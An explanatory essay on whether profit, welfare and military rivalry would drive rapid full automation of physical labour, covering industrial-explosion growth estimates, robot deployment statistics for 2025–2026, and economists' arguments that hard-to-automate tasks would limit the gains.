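# Why firms and states would want to automate physical labour quickly: profit, relief of hunger and disease, and military rivalry

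## What automating physical labour means and who stands to gain

Physical labour is the work of moving, handling, building or repairing things, such as laying bricks, picking fruit, wiring a house or turning a patient in a hospital bed. Machines have done parts of it since the first water mills, and people have done the rest. Some researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now consider the possibility of machines doing all of it, including building and repairing the machines themselves. This could raise production enormously. Whether firms and states would hurry to do it depends on their reasons. The usual ones are profit, relief from hunger and disease, and military strength, but different people hold them, and they do not always favour the same choices.

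### From single tasks to full automation

People call almost any machine that moves by itself a robot, but the International Federation of Robotics (2026), the trade body that compiles the industry's statistics, uses narrower definitions from the International Organization for Standardization. An industrial robot is an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" with at least three programmable axes, which in practice mostly means a jointed arm on a factory floor. A service robot does useful tasks for people or equipment, at home or at work. These statistics track machines that an owner can reprogram for new tasks. They miss a lot of other mechanisation, such as combine harvesters, each of which replaces dozens of labourers.

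Most automation so far has covered individual tasks. In a car plant, robots weld the body while people thread the wiring through it. Faster welding robots raise output only until cars arrive faster than people can wire them. Wiring is then a bottleneck task, meaning one that limits total output because production needs it and machines cannot yet do it. Full automation means that machines do every task needed for production, including making more machines.

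The step from automating nearly all physical labour to automating all of it matters because, until then, the number of workers limits how many machines a country can use. If one worker can tend ten machines, a country with ten million workers can use at most a hundred million. Machines that need no tending remove that limit. If a stock of M machines builds gM new ones each year, beyond replacing those that wear out, it grows to M(1 + g)^t after t years, until land, energy or raw materials run short. The stock doubles in a little over seven years if g is 10%, and every year if g is 100%.

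Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could direct such machines. Definitions vary, but the relevant one for an employer is AI that can match people at cognitive work and do it at a competitive cost. AGI would need robots to do physical work, but it could design and control them and plan the factories that make them.

### The industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how automating physical labour might lead to an industrial explosion, in which physical production compounds rapidly once machines can build the machines that replace workers. The note comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Davidson and Hadshar call the note rough and are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

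The name echoes "intelligence explosion", the older idea that AI able to do AI research would speed up its own improvement. Davidson and Hadshar expect an intelligence explosion to come first. AI research involves a narrower range of tasks than physical work, documents and screen recordings provide examples to learn from, and software avoids the practical difficulties of working in the physical world. A developer can also run millions of copies of a trained AI at once, whereas factories would need years to build millions of robots, even with a perfect humanoid design.

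There would then be a period when AI thinking is plentiful but capable robots are scarce. Davidson and Hadshar think people would do the physical work in this first stage, which they call AI-directed human labour. Workers would wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch and advise them as they work. The AI would use the same data to improve the layout and methods of whole factories, and it would coordinate many people on complicated projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output would rise about tenfold, based on multiplying three rough factors: 2 for workers getting closer to the performance of the best workers, 3 for firms getting closer to that of the best-run firms, and 2 for office workers moving into manual jobs after AI has taken over their old ones.

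That tenfold figure is probably generous. Part of the large productivity gap between firms reflects better equipment, location and recruitment, which an adviser in an earpiece cannot pass on. The factors for workers and for firms may also overlap, since good firms tend to hire good workers. Even a threefold gain would be very large by historical standards, though it would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently a person can work.

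Past that limit, further demand for physical work would go to robots, and the second stage is the fully autonomous robot factory. Davidson and Hadshar expect a gradual handover, with people keeping the tasks at which they have a strong comparative advantage until robots outdo the best manual workers at everything. The factories would reproduce collectively, with plants making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, rather than any single robot copying itself. Many of the early robots might be humanoid, because today's tools, vehicles and workplaces suit human bodies, but later designs would drop the human form wherever another shape works better. Growth starts to compound at this stage, and the first autonomous robots might mostly build more robots, since nothing else they could make would be worth as much.

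The last stage is nanotechnology, very small machines that assemble a wide range of structures. The argument for it is that small things are quicker to build, since bacteria multiply faster than large organisms and a small object has more surface area relative to its mass for taking in material. Nobody has built a general-purpose machine of this kind, and the support for the idea is mostly analogy with biology. The case that firms and states would want robot factories does not depend on nanotechnology.

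Davidson and Hadshar think the incentives to push towards an industrial explosion "will be huge". They do not claim that the sequence is bound to happen, and they allow that people may choose not to automate physical labour fully.

### Profit, welfare and strategic advantage

Firms and investors seek profit. A firm buys a machine if it expects to earn back the cost soon enough, and the time this takes is called the payback time. A firm that automates before its competitors can keep the savings for a while. Once competitors own the same machines, prices fall and much of the gain passes to customers. Workers who lose their jobs to the machines also benefit from lower prices, but they may lose far more in wages.

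The welfare incentive is that automating physical labour could reduce hunger and disease and, according to Davidson and Hadshar, give everyone a level of material comfort that only the very wealthiest now enjoy. Governments, charities and voters are mainly the ones who act on this incentive, because the people who would benefit most are the least able to pay. Davidson and Hadshar say only that cheap physical labour would make such relief possible, and someone would still have to use the machines for this purpose and pay for it.

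States would want to automate physical labour quickly to gain a strategic advantage. Abundant machine labour would allow new military technologies, and Davidson and Hadshar expect rivals to compete for them. They add that if the explosion were fast, the leading nation could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage over the rest of the world. A lead large enough to dominate all rivals is called a decisive strategic advantage. Unlike a harvest or a vaccine, a lead has value only relative to someone else's position. If two rivals both double their output of drones, neither moves ahead despite the expense.

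A machine can be worth much more to society than to its owner. In an invented example, a machine that costs $100,000 digs drainage ditches in a malarial district. Its owner earns $8,000 a year, after running costs, from farmers who pay for drier fields. The drained land also breeds fewer mosquitoes, so nearby households, who pay nothing, avoid illness, a benefit worth $30,000 a year to them. The private return, what the investment earns for those who pay for it, is 8% a year. The social return, what it is worth to everyone it affects, is 38%. An investor who can earn 10% elsewhere would reject the machine, although its benefits to the whole district would exceed its purchase price in under three years. A subsidy of a little over $2,000 a year would make it the better investment.

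The private return can also exceed the social return. If the same machine is used in a warehouse, where it saves the owner $25,000 a year, and the worker it replaces ends up in a job that pays $10,000 less, the private return is 25% and the social return is 15%. Profit alone would therefore bring too few ditch-digging machines and, counting the effects on everyone, too strong an incentive to install some of the warehouse machines.

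Buyers often act on several motives at once. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) describes how China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 puts robotics at the centre of the country's industrial system, with robots as main drivers of economic growth. State-owned enterprises placed many of the 2025 orders for humanoid robots in China, which came to more than 2 billion yuan ($295 million), according to Morgan Stanley figures in Fortune (2026). They wanted the robots for power plants, data centres and entertainment. It is hard to tell how much of such an order rests on expected profit and how much on national policy.

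### How far physical automation had come by late 2026

Factories had about 5 million industrial robots in operation at the end of 2025, 9% more than a year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed more than 600,000 new robots during 2025, 59% of them in China. Installations fell or stayed flat in most other large markets. Countries rank rather differently by robot density, according to the federation's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026).

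| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change on 2024 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 193 |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% | 323 |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% | 452 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,066 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% | 469 |
| World | over 600,000 | +11% | 152 |

China had around 2 million robots in use in 2024, about 4.5 times as many as Japan, but its manufacturing workforce is so large that it ranks 19th in robots per manufacturing employee. South Korea ranks first, with roughly one robot for every nine manufacturing employees, compared with a world average of one for every 66. Growth does not look explosive yet. A stock that grows by 9% a year doubles in about eight years, and the International Federation of Robotics forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029, which implies that annual installations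 will grow by 7 or 8% a year from 2025.

In 2025, suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots for work outside the factory, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Nearly half of them move goods. The true total is higher because the federation counted sales by a sample of 238 suppliers and did not scale the figure up to the whole industry.

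Humanoid robots get most of the attention, but the statistics on them are poor. For 2025, the same release gives about 7,000 full-size machines, taller than 140 cm. The research firm Omdia estimated roughly 13,000 of all sizes (Ngo, 2026, *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*), and Interact Analysis put production at over 20,000. For the first half of 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists worldwide estimates of 19,100 and more than 22,000, as well as a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000. The market research company IDC estimated nearly 25,000 (Gasgoo, 2026, *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1*). The figures differ partly because firms use different height limits and some count production while others count shipments. Every worldwide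 estimate that includes a comparison with the year before shows shipments at least tripling, and Chinese makers dominate every count that gives a breakdown.

Few of these robots do the work that the industrial explosion requires. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that over 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. Another 19% went to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. The total was 22,000, so about 4,000 went to factories and warehouses. Factories install something like 300,000 ordinary industrial robots every six months. Wang (2026) reported in *Humanoid robot production surges*, written for Interact Analysis, that only around 10% of the humanoids made in 2025 reached real-world applications.

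Smart Analytics Global, another research firm, gave Bloomberg a conflicting figure, saying that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments in the first half of 2026. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) repeats this figure. Both breakdowns could be right if "commercial" includes robots that dance at paid events, but WAM's report does not define the word. Susanne Bieller, secretary general of the International Federation of Robotics, sides with the lower estimates. In The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026), she said that many humanoids sold in 2025 did no productive work, and that carmakers were running pilots with single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots per company.

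The paid work humanoids do so far is fairly specific. AgiBot, the largest maker, has groups of its G2 robots at the electronics manufacturer Longcheer and the car-parts supplier Joyson, where they load and unload machines and do some assembly. Galbot's robots work in pharmacies run with the delivery company Meituan, a project that had moved from pilot to daily operation by the third quarter of 2026. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports Counterpoint's finding that more than 16,000 humanoids shipped that quarter, with most of the growth from theme parks, shops and reception desks. Deployments in factories and warehouses were still at the proof-of-concept stage. The International Federation of Robotics notes that current applications often require a human to operate the robot remotely, so a person is still doing the work.

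Prices are less certain than shipments. Davidson and Hadshar used a range of $30,000 to $150,000 per humanoid in 2025. Company accounts suggest that the typical machine now sells near or below the bottom of that range. By its own account in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), AgiBot took in close to $300 million in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 humanoids, or about $31,000 for each one. The average selling price is probably lower because the revenue includes other products, although the robots that AgiBot rents out would have the opposite effect on the estimate. The best-selling models are small ones for shows and laboratories, so the average is a poor guide to the price of a robot that could do a factory job. For now, the International Federation of Robotics sees no strong business case for humanoids, especially in industry.

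Opinions differ on what would change if AI could control such machines as well as a skilled worker controls their hands. Davidson and Hadshar think that economic incentives would then lead to full automation unless people prevented it, and that growth could become very fast. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, the founders of the automation company Mechanize, also expect competition to lead to full automation. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones emphasise that the tasks machines cannot do would limit total output, however cheap everything else became. A third view is that the outcome depends on politics. The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey has argued that rulers and workers often blocked machines that would have been profitable, and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson have argued that societies can choose which technologies they build.

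## The case that profit and rivalry would make full automation fast

Several researchers argue that with AGI, the size of the workforce would no longer limit production, because factories could build robot workers as well as machines. Owners could use the extra output to build more factories and robots. Whoever started first would become richer and more powerful than everyone else, and places that refused to automate would lose work to places that did.

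Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, made this argument in a 2024 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. Davidson and Hadshar reached similar conclusions in their Forethought note a year later, using rough estimates of what robots cost and earn. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses data on US industry and assumes no new technology beyond AGI.

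All of them expect an AI that can do people's cognitive work to be able to control machines well enough to do their physical work too. Binder argues that poor control, rather than poor hardware, has been the obstacle. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance, at great expense. People have found it worthwhile to control machines remotely where nobody could be physically present. Operators have handled radioactive material this way since the late 1940s, and others have built structures under the sea and performed surgery. Binder concludes that a machine can do skilled physical work if its controller is competent. The machine's hands need not be very good, since amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense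 of touch.

This is decent evidence for many jobs, but people have mostly used remote control for work that justified slow and costly equipment. Handling radioactive material from behind a wall doesn't show that a remotely controlled robot could re-roof a house as quickly and cheaply as a roofer. Binder also thinks that current AI is not close to AGI, so the poor record of humanoids in factories is weak evidence about his claim.

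### How soon a robot could pay for another one

In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour, so it pays for itself after 1,000 hours of work. That takes six weeks if the robot works around the clock, or 168 hours a week, compared with 25 weeks if it works 40 hours a week.

Binder's calculation leaves out electricity, repairs and the cost of running the AI. The robot's price is also a forecast of what humanoids should cost if companies made as many of them as cars, which contain similar motors, batteries and metal parts. But even a robot that cost ten times as much would still pay for itself in 60 weeks.

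The $30 wage is a bigger problem because it would not last. Once millions of robots competed for the same jobs, the price of an hour's work would fall, and each new robot would take longer to pay for itself. Suppose a robot costs $30,000 and lasts five years, and its buyer wants a return of 10% a year. After running costs, it has to earn roughly $9,000 a year ($6,000 to cover wear and $3,000 for the return), or about $1 an hour if it runs nonstop. Investors would therefore have reason to keep buying robots until the price of an hour of robot labour fell to about $1 plus running costs. Early owners would make the extraordinary profits, which gives firms a good reason to automate quickly.

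Davidson and Hadshar work through a similar example, in which humanoid robots that can do every physical task appear overnight and build more of themselves without human help. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times the hours and, with AI directing it, be twice as productive as the average worker, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If a robot cost $100,000 to make, it would earn enough in five months to pay for a second one, so the number of robots could double every five months. Davidson and Hadshar then ask what would slow this growth.

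That is too fast, they argue, because the $100,000 includes only a small share of the factory's cost. A manufacturer might spread that cost over ten years of production. If the number of robots has to double in a year, existing factories soon run out of capacity, and each new one has to earn back its cost in one year instead of ten. The factory cost per robot then rises tenfold.

Suppose factories and equipment account for $30,000 of the $100,000. If the doubling time is T years, a robot would cost $70,000 + $30,000 × 10/T and would earn $240,000 × T before the next doubling. These amounts are equal when T is about 1.3 years. Even if factories and equipment accounted for the whole $100,000, T would be only about two years.

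Building faster also raises costs. A new factory usually takes one to two years to build, but for the number of robots to double in five months, builders would have to finish factories in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar expect very large cost penalties at that pace, if builders could manage it at all, but only small ones at a doubling time of two years. Accounting for both effects, they raise their estimate of the doubling time from five months to between one and two years. They then lower it to about a year or less, because part of a robot's cost today is the pay of engineers and managers, whose work AI would do cheaply. They estimate that if this pay is half the cost, the doubling time would halve.

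They put more weight on another method, which compares what manufacturers own with what they produce. In 2022, US manufacturers had about $5.4 trillion of physical capital, such as buildings and machines. Their value added, meaning the value of their output minus the materials and services they bought, was about $2.6 trillion. If all of that value took the form of new factories and machines, manufacturers could duplicate everything they own in 5.4/2.6 years, or about two. (The note prints billions instead of trillions, and its summary table has the ratios for both methods upside down.)

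Construction delays and the cost of the labour that the ratio ignores would lengthen the two years. Running the factories day and night would shorten them, and Davidson and Hadshar think that better management by AI might cut the time by a further factor of two to four. With these adjustments, they again arrive at about a year or less. Their closing estimate for the real world is looser, at a few years rather than months or decades. They cite as precedents solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which have each doubled about every two years when demand was high.

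Both methods reach their answer through large, uncertain adjustments for what AI could do, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The ratio for manufacturing also assumes the sector could expand alone. A steelworks that doubles its output needs twice as much ore and electricity, and the $5.4 trillion does not include the mines and power stations that supply them. A factory that makes breakfast cereal also cannot switch to making lathes.

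Shulman expects even faster growth. He told 80,000 Hours that a $30,000 AI chip has roughly the computing power of a human brain, and would pay for itself in 300 hours if it did the work of someone who earns $100 an hour. With good enough AI, an industrial robot costing $50,000 to $100,000 could replace several factory workers. The best solar panels already take less than a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. Shulman acknowledges that rapid expansion would be expensive. The chipmaker TSMC had about $70 billion of revenue in 2022 and about $100 billion of plant and equipment, so it would have to charge much more if it had to pay for a complete new set of factories from each year's sales. He still thinks the economy could double in well under a year, and that energy production might eventually double in a month. The one-month figure assumes that solar technology will improve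 about another tenfold, which is possible but a guess.

He also explains why profitable industries do not already expand this fast. Chipmakers have to pay for new plants long before they sell anything, and many that built too much went bankrupt when demand fell. A six-week payback time would remove most of this risk, but only for investors who believed in it before seeing it.

### How fast the whole economy could grow

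An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry to make its product, which avoids the mistake of treating one sector as if it could expand alone. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection came within a couple of percentage points. The US government now surveys businesses every five years to update its tables, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry holds.

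An invented country with two industries shows how such tables can give a growth rate. Each machine in the steelworks makes 4 tonnes of steel a year. Each machine in the machine works builds 2 new machines a year, and each new machine takes 2 tonnes of steel. The machines need no workers and never wear out. The country starts with 1,000 machines.

If it puts 800 machines in the steelworks and 200 in the machine works, it builds 400 new machines and has a lot of steel left over. If it reverses those numbers, it again builds only 400, because the steel runs out. With 500 in each, the steelworks makes 2,000 tonnes, exactly enough for the 1,000 new machines that the machine works can build. The number of machines doubles in a year, and no other division gives faster growth.

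The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find this maximum rate for any number of industries. Suppose the country makes s tonnes of steel and m new machines a year. Each new machine takes 2 tonnes of steel, so s = 2m. The country uses s/4 machines to make steel and m/2 to make machines. For the total number of machines to grow at a rate g, it must build m = g(s/4 + m/2) new machines a year. Replacing s with 2m gives m = gm, so g is 1, or 100% a year. Real tables give hundreds of such equations, and a computer finds the highest growth rate at which every industry still gets the supplies it needs.

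Binder made this calculation with the US tables for 2017, the latest available, which cover 402 industries. He found that physical output could double roughly every year if robots and computer chips replaced the workers and production methods otherwise stayed the same. Tables for other advanced economies gave comparable results. Even a tenfold increase in the cost of the robots and chips made little difference, because they are a small part of total output.

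| Binder's assumptions | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| The economy reinvests all its output | about a year |
| New capacity takes time to build | well under two years |
| The economy reinvests half its output | 20 months |
| The economy burns no fossil fuels, at today's costs | closer to two years than one |
| Growth starts from today's economy (electricity only) | about four years, then another two |

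The country with two industries helps show why delays and consumption slow growth without stopping it. If new machines took an extra year to install, then once the first delayed machines arrived, the number in use would rise from 1,000 to 2,000, 3,000, 5,000 and 8,000 in successive years. That is growth of about 62% a year, or a doubling every 17 months. If the machines arrived on time but the country sold half of them abroad in exchange for consumer goods, the number in use would grow by 50% a year and double in a little over 20 months. The supply of consumer goods would double just as often, so people would benefit while the growth was still under way.

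Today's economy grows much more slowly partly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces. Most of the rest replaces buildings and equipment that have worn out. Binder argues this is sensible while workers are scarce, since there would be nobody to staff extra factories. If factories could produce their own workers, reinvesting far more would be profitable.

The economy in his calculation would mostly produce machinery, materials, energy and more factories. Its growth would not depend on whether AI could replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters, but it would depend heavily on whether robots could do every job in construction, machining and assembly, because a bottleneck task in any of them could hold back the rest.

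Binder thinks his figures are, if anything, too low, because manufacturers designed their 2017 methods around human workers and human wages. Worsening supplies of raw materials would tend to make the figures too high. He expects this effect to be small for minerals, since mining is only about 1% of output, but thinks cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold.

The first doubling would take longer because today's economy has few robots and too few of the machine tools that build them. Binder modelled this build-out with a simpler set of 71 industries. In the model, total production took several years to double, and the number of robots rose from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. Electricity grew more slowly because power stations need a lot of capital. Investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would become more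 expensive at first. Factories might also employ more people while the boom lasted.

In the build-out model, a planner decides how much each industry should invest, but actual investors would make these decisions separately. A company would not want to build a robot factory unless it expected others to build the power stations and toolmaking plants it relied on, and the chipmakers' experience suggests that some companies would wait. Binder treats slow adoption as a delay of a few years at worst. He expects AGI to spread more like an arrival of skilled workers than like cars or railways, because employers could give it tasks without rebuilding everything around it. That seems fair for software but less so for robots, which someone has to build, deliver and repair.

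All of this assumes technology stops improving after AGI. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to become cheaper as companies make more of them, and each halving of the cost would halve the doubling time. Judging from other industries, they think the number of robots would double between one and five times for each halving of the cost. Suppose each halving takes three doublings, and the first three doublings take a year each. The next three then take 18 months in total and the three after that take nine months, so there are 512 times as many robots after five and a quarter years.

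That pattern could not continue indefinitely, because the number of robots would become infinite after six years. Davidson and Hadshar suggest, by analogy with fruit flies and rats, that the shortest possible doubling time is days or weeks. The acceleration is the weakest part of their estimate, because they have no trustworthy data on how quickly robots get cheaper. They also acknowledge that any kind of machine or factory that improved more slowly could hold back the rest.

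### Whether a place that refused could stop it

Binder accepts that regulation would slow automation, but thinks governments would find it very hard to stop it completely, because people could build an automated economy almost anywhere. If one US state banned robots, investors would build in the next state, which would collect the income. If the whole United States gave up the technology and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the robots and the AI. The temptation to allow them would last as long as the ban, and Binder thinks someone would give in.

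Shulman gave 80,000 Hours the example of the United Arab Emirates, which built up Dubai and Abu Dhabi partly by offering businesses favourable conditions. If the United States turned down construction that would bring in millions of dollars per person, he thinks the Emirates would allow it to make their own people a hundred times richer. Stricter countries would then see the wealth they were missing and feel pressure to relax their rules.

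Shulman thinks automation would be harder to hold back than nuclear power or genetically modified crops, which many countries have restricted despite their benefits. France gets cheap electricity from its reactors, but it cannot supply the whole world, and its neighbours lose fairly little by using something else. An automated economy could start in one country and then expand through its trading partners and into the oceans and space, so a few permissive places would be enough to realise most of the gains. Refusing automation could also leave a country militarily helpless, which was never true of refusing civilian reactors.

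Only one place has to accept the new industry. If 20 countries could host it and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 refuse is only 12%.

However, countries would not decide independently. A small country that wanted to accept would need chips, machine tools and AI systems that only a few other countries make. Shulman himself describes the Netherlands' importance to American controls on chip exports, because a Dutch company makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. A few governments acting together could probably deny a small country what it needed for some years, especially early on, when Binder expects machine tools to be in short supply. National law could also stop one US state from undercutting another. The argument is much stronger for countries that already have large industries, such as China and the United States. Each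 would have to trust the other not to start, and if production doubled every year, a two-year lead would mean four times the production.

### Possible growth and likely growth

The possibility of fast growth does not show that anyone will choose it. Grilo (2026) recommends Binder's article in the forum post *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* and objects that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but show "very little about its likelihood".

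This is right about the input-output results, which are estimates of how fast output would grow if AGI existed, robots could do every job in the supply chain, and owners reinvested most of what they produced. Someone who gave the first condition a 70% chance, and each of the others a 70% chance if the earlier ones held, would put the chance of all three at 34%. Finding that output could double every year rather than every two years would not directly change the 34%.

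The size of the gain might have an indirect effect, because it influences what people choose. An economy that grows by 3% a year is 16% larger after five years, while one that doubles every year is 32 times as large. Voters have often accepted slightly slower growth in return for something else they valued, but nobody has ever had to turn down growth this fast.

The slow start would weaken this incentive. For the first four years or so of the build-out, a country that refused would fall behind by at most a factor of two in electricity. Meanwhile, people in the country that accepted would pay more for physical goods, and many would change jobs. Politicians would face these problems within one or two elections, before most of the gains arrived.

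Binder expects owners to reinvest most of their output because they would otherwise fall behind their competitors. In the country with two industries, an owner who reinvested everything would have eight times as many machines after three years, while one who reinvested half would have 3.4 times as many. This gap is a strong reason to keep investing if the other owner is a threat, but a weaker one for a company with no serious competitors or for countries that have found a way to limit their rivalry.

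Davidson and Hadshar say only that people might choose otherwise, but Shulman gave a rough probability. He told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that a transition of this kind was more likely than not to be clearly under way within 20 years.

His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether people who had just become ten or a hundred times richer might want to slow down and protect what they had. Shulman thought they might well avoid the maximum speed, for example by letting the economy double every year instead of every month. But they would need their rivals to agree, because the same worries about safety would make them afraid of anyone who kept going. Voters might also object if they expected faster growth to bring cures for deadly diseases. He thought military competition would be the strongest pressure against slowing down, and that the great powers could slow things considerably if they found a way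 to limit that competition. He did not estimate how likely that was, and said he would be happy to argue with people who put the chance of such a slowdown anywhere from 10% to 90%.

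## The case that hard-to-automate tasks would limit the gains

Binder's growth rates, like those of Davidson and Hadshar, require robots that can do every job needed to make more robots. Many economists expect some jobs to remain hard to automate for decades and to become bottlenecks for everything else.

Farming shows how hard-to-automate tasks have limited the gains from automation before. In 2018, a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine harvester. The economist Benjamin Jones gave this example in a 2021 review of Davidson's report on AI and growth. Machines like this made food so cheap that agriculture fell from about half of the economy to a couple of percent. Most spending moved to things that have improved slowly, such as mending windows, treating broken limbs and crossing town. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

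In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti found a similar pattern for computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3% since the dot-com boom, because the price of computing fell faster than people found new uses for it.

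Robot owners could face the same problem. If robots made bricks and concrete almost free while electricians stayed scarce, builders would spend most of their money on electricians, and another brick-making robot would earn its owner very little.

### A worked example

How much the remaining tasks matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers switch between inputs when relative prices change. If the elasticity is 0.5 and one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, producers increase their relative use of it by only about 5%, so its share of their spending falls. At an elasticity of zero, they need the tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs one steering wheel and four road wheels. At an elasticity of one or more, an unlimited supply of a single task would make total output unlimited.

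Suppose production needs ten equally important tasks and the elasticity is 0.5. If y₁ is the amount of the first task, y₂ the amount of the second and so on, total output is

Y = 10 / (1/y₁ + 1/y₂ + … + 1/y₁₀).

With one unit of each task, output is 1. If machines then do nine of the ten tasks without limit, nine of the fractions shrink to zero and output rises to 10. The average speed of a journey with ten equal legs follows the same formula. If nine legs took no time, the journey would be ten times as fast, and only speeding up the tenth leg could make it faster.

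This assumes that the people who used to do the nine tasks now do nothing. If they all move to the tenth task, ten times as many people do it, y₁₀ rises to 10, and output rises to 100. In general, raising the output of a share s of the tasks without limit multiplies total output by 1/(1−s) if the freed workers stay idle and by 1/(1−s)² if they move to the remaining tasks. Other elasticities give very different results.

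| Elasticity of substitution | Half the tasks automated, workers idle | Half automated, workers move | 95% automated, workers idle | 95% automated, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 20 | 400 |
| 2/3 | 4 | 8 | 400 | 8,000 |

Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This assumes that tasks are needed in fixed proportions and that all workers move to the remaining task. The first assumption is cautious, because production could grow further if more of the automated tasks could partly make up for less of the remaining one. The second is optimistic, because accountants and shop assistants would have to do the remaining task as well as the people who already do it. AI instructions through an earpiece might get them some of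 the way.

Binder expects someone to have automated the last tasks by the time production has grown 20-fold. If production doubled every year, it would grow that much in a little over four years. To keep doubling every year after that in fixed proportions, industry would have to halve the human labour in each unit of output every year.

Economists who estimate much smaller gains often leave out the work that people replaced by AI could do on other tasks. Benjamin Jones told Davidson that even if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson replied that a standard elasticity of 2/3 would make the increase fourfold. Neither figure includes the replaced workers' extra work, which would at least double output if they could all move to the remaining tasks.

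Jones and Tonetti make a similar calculation for all work that people could do remotely on a computer, which they take to be a third of the economy. With an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited automation of this work would raise output by less than a fifth. But if the freed office workers moved into the remaining jobs and doubled the workforce there, output would rise by nearly 50%. Once investors had doubled the buildings and equipment too, output would be about 2.4 times its original level. The low elasticity still limits the gain, but much of the apparent limit comes from assuming that the freed workers stop working.

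The choice of 0.3 has reasonable support. Studies of how easily firms replace workers with equipment mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Those figures include the effect of firms automating more tasks, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower.

### What economists have forecast

In one of the best-known early forecasts, Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. Productivity growth here means growth in output beyond what extra workers and equipment explain. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and arrived at 0.7 points. Binder objects that such a forecast essentially freezes AI at its 2023 abilities for ten years.

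The data have other weaknesses, which the economist Philip Trammell discussed in *Economics of AI*, an interview by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends. Acemoglu relied on estimates of which tasks language models could help with. Researchers had made these estimates by asking a language model to guess and adjusting its instructions until its answers matched human judgements. The results described GPT-4, and nobody had repeated the exercise for its successors when Trammell gave the interview. Acemoglu's figure may have been a fair estimate of what the chatbots of 2023 would do for office work, but it is weak evidence about robots that could lay pipes.

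In Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Charles Jones expects AI to keep improving very rapidly but to have only a modest effect on growth. He calls the scarce tasks "weak links", and in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of them.

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much weak links have mattered so far. They had OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, draw up long lists of essential tasks for US business as a whole and for industries such as farming and car manufacturing, and estimate how far machines had taken over each task at different dates. They call this measurement "heroic" because it relies on the AI tool. By its estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

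Jones and Tonetti combined these shares with government data on output, wages and equipment, and found that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. For example, a graduate without a computer is probably not much better at writing an essay than a graduate was in 1950. Most growth came from giving more tasks to the improving machines. If firms had stopped doing this in 1950, and machines had kept improving only at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of productivity growth since then would not have happened.

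The gap of 3.6 points almost vanishes if machines took over tasks at half the rate that Deep Research estimated. Jones and Tonetti mark the March 2026 paper as preliminary, and its results have changed between drafts. A summary of their February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), gives automation's share of past growth as around half.

In their projections, Jones and Tonetti assume that automation also speeds up research, which leads to better machines and further automation. If machines continue to improve as they have in US business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. The projections for the next 75 years look the same whether or not some tasks will always need people.

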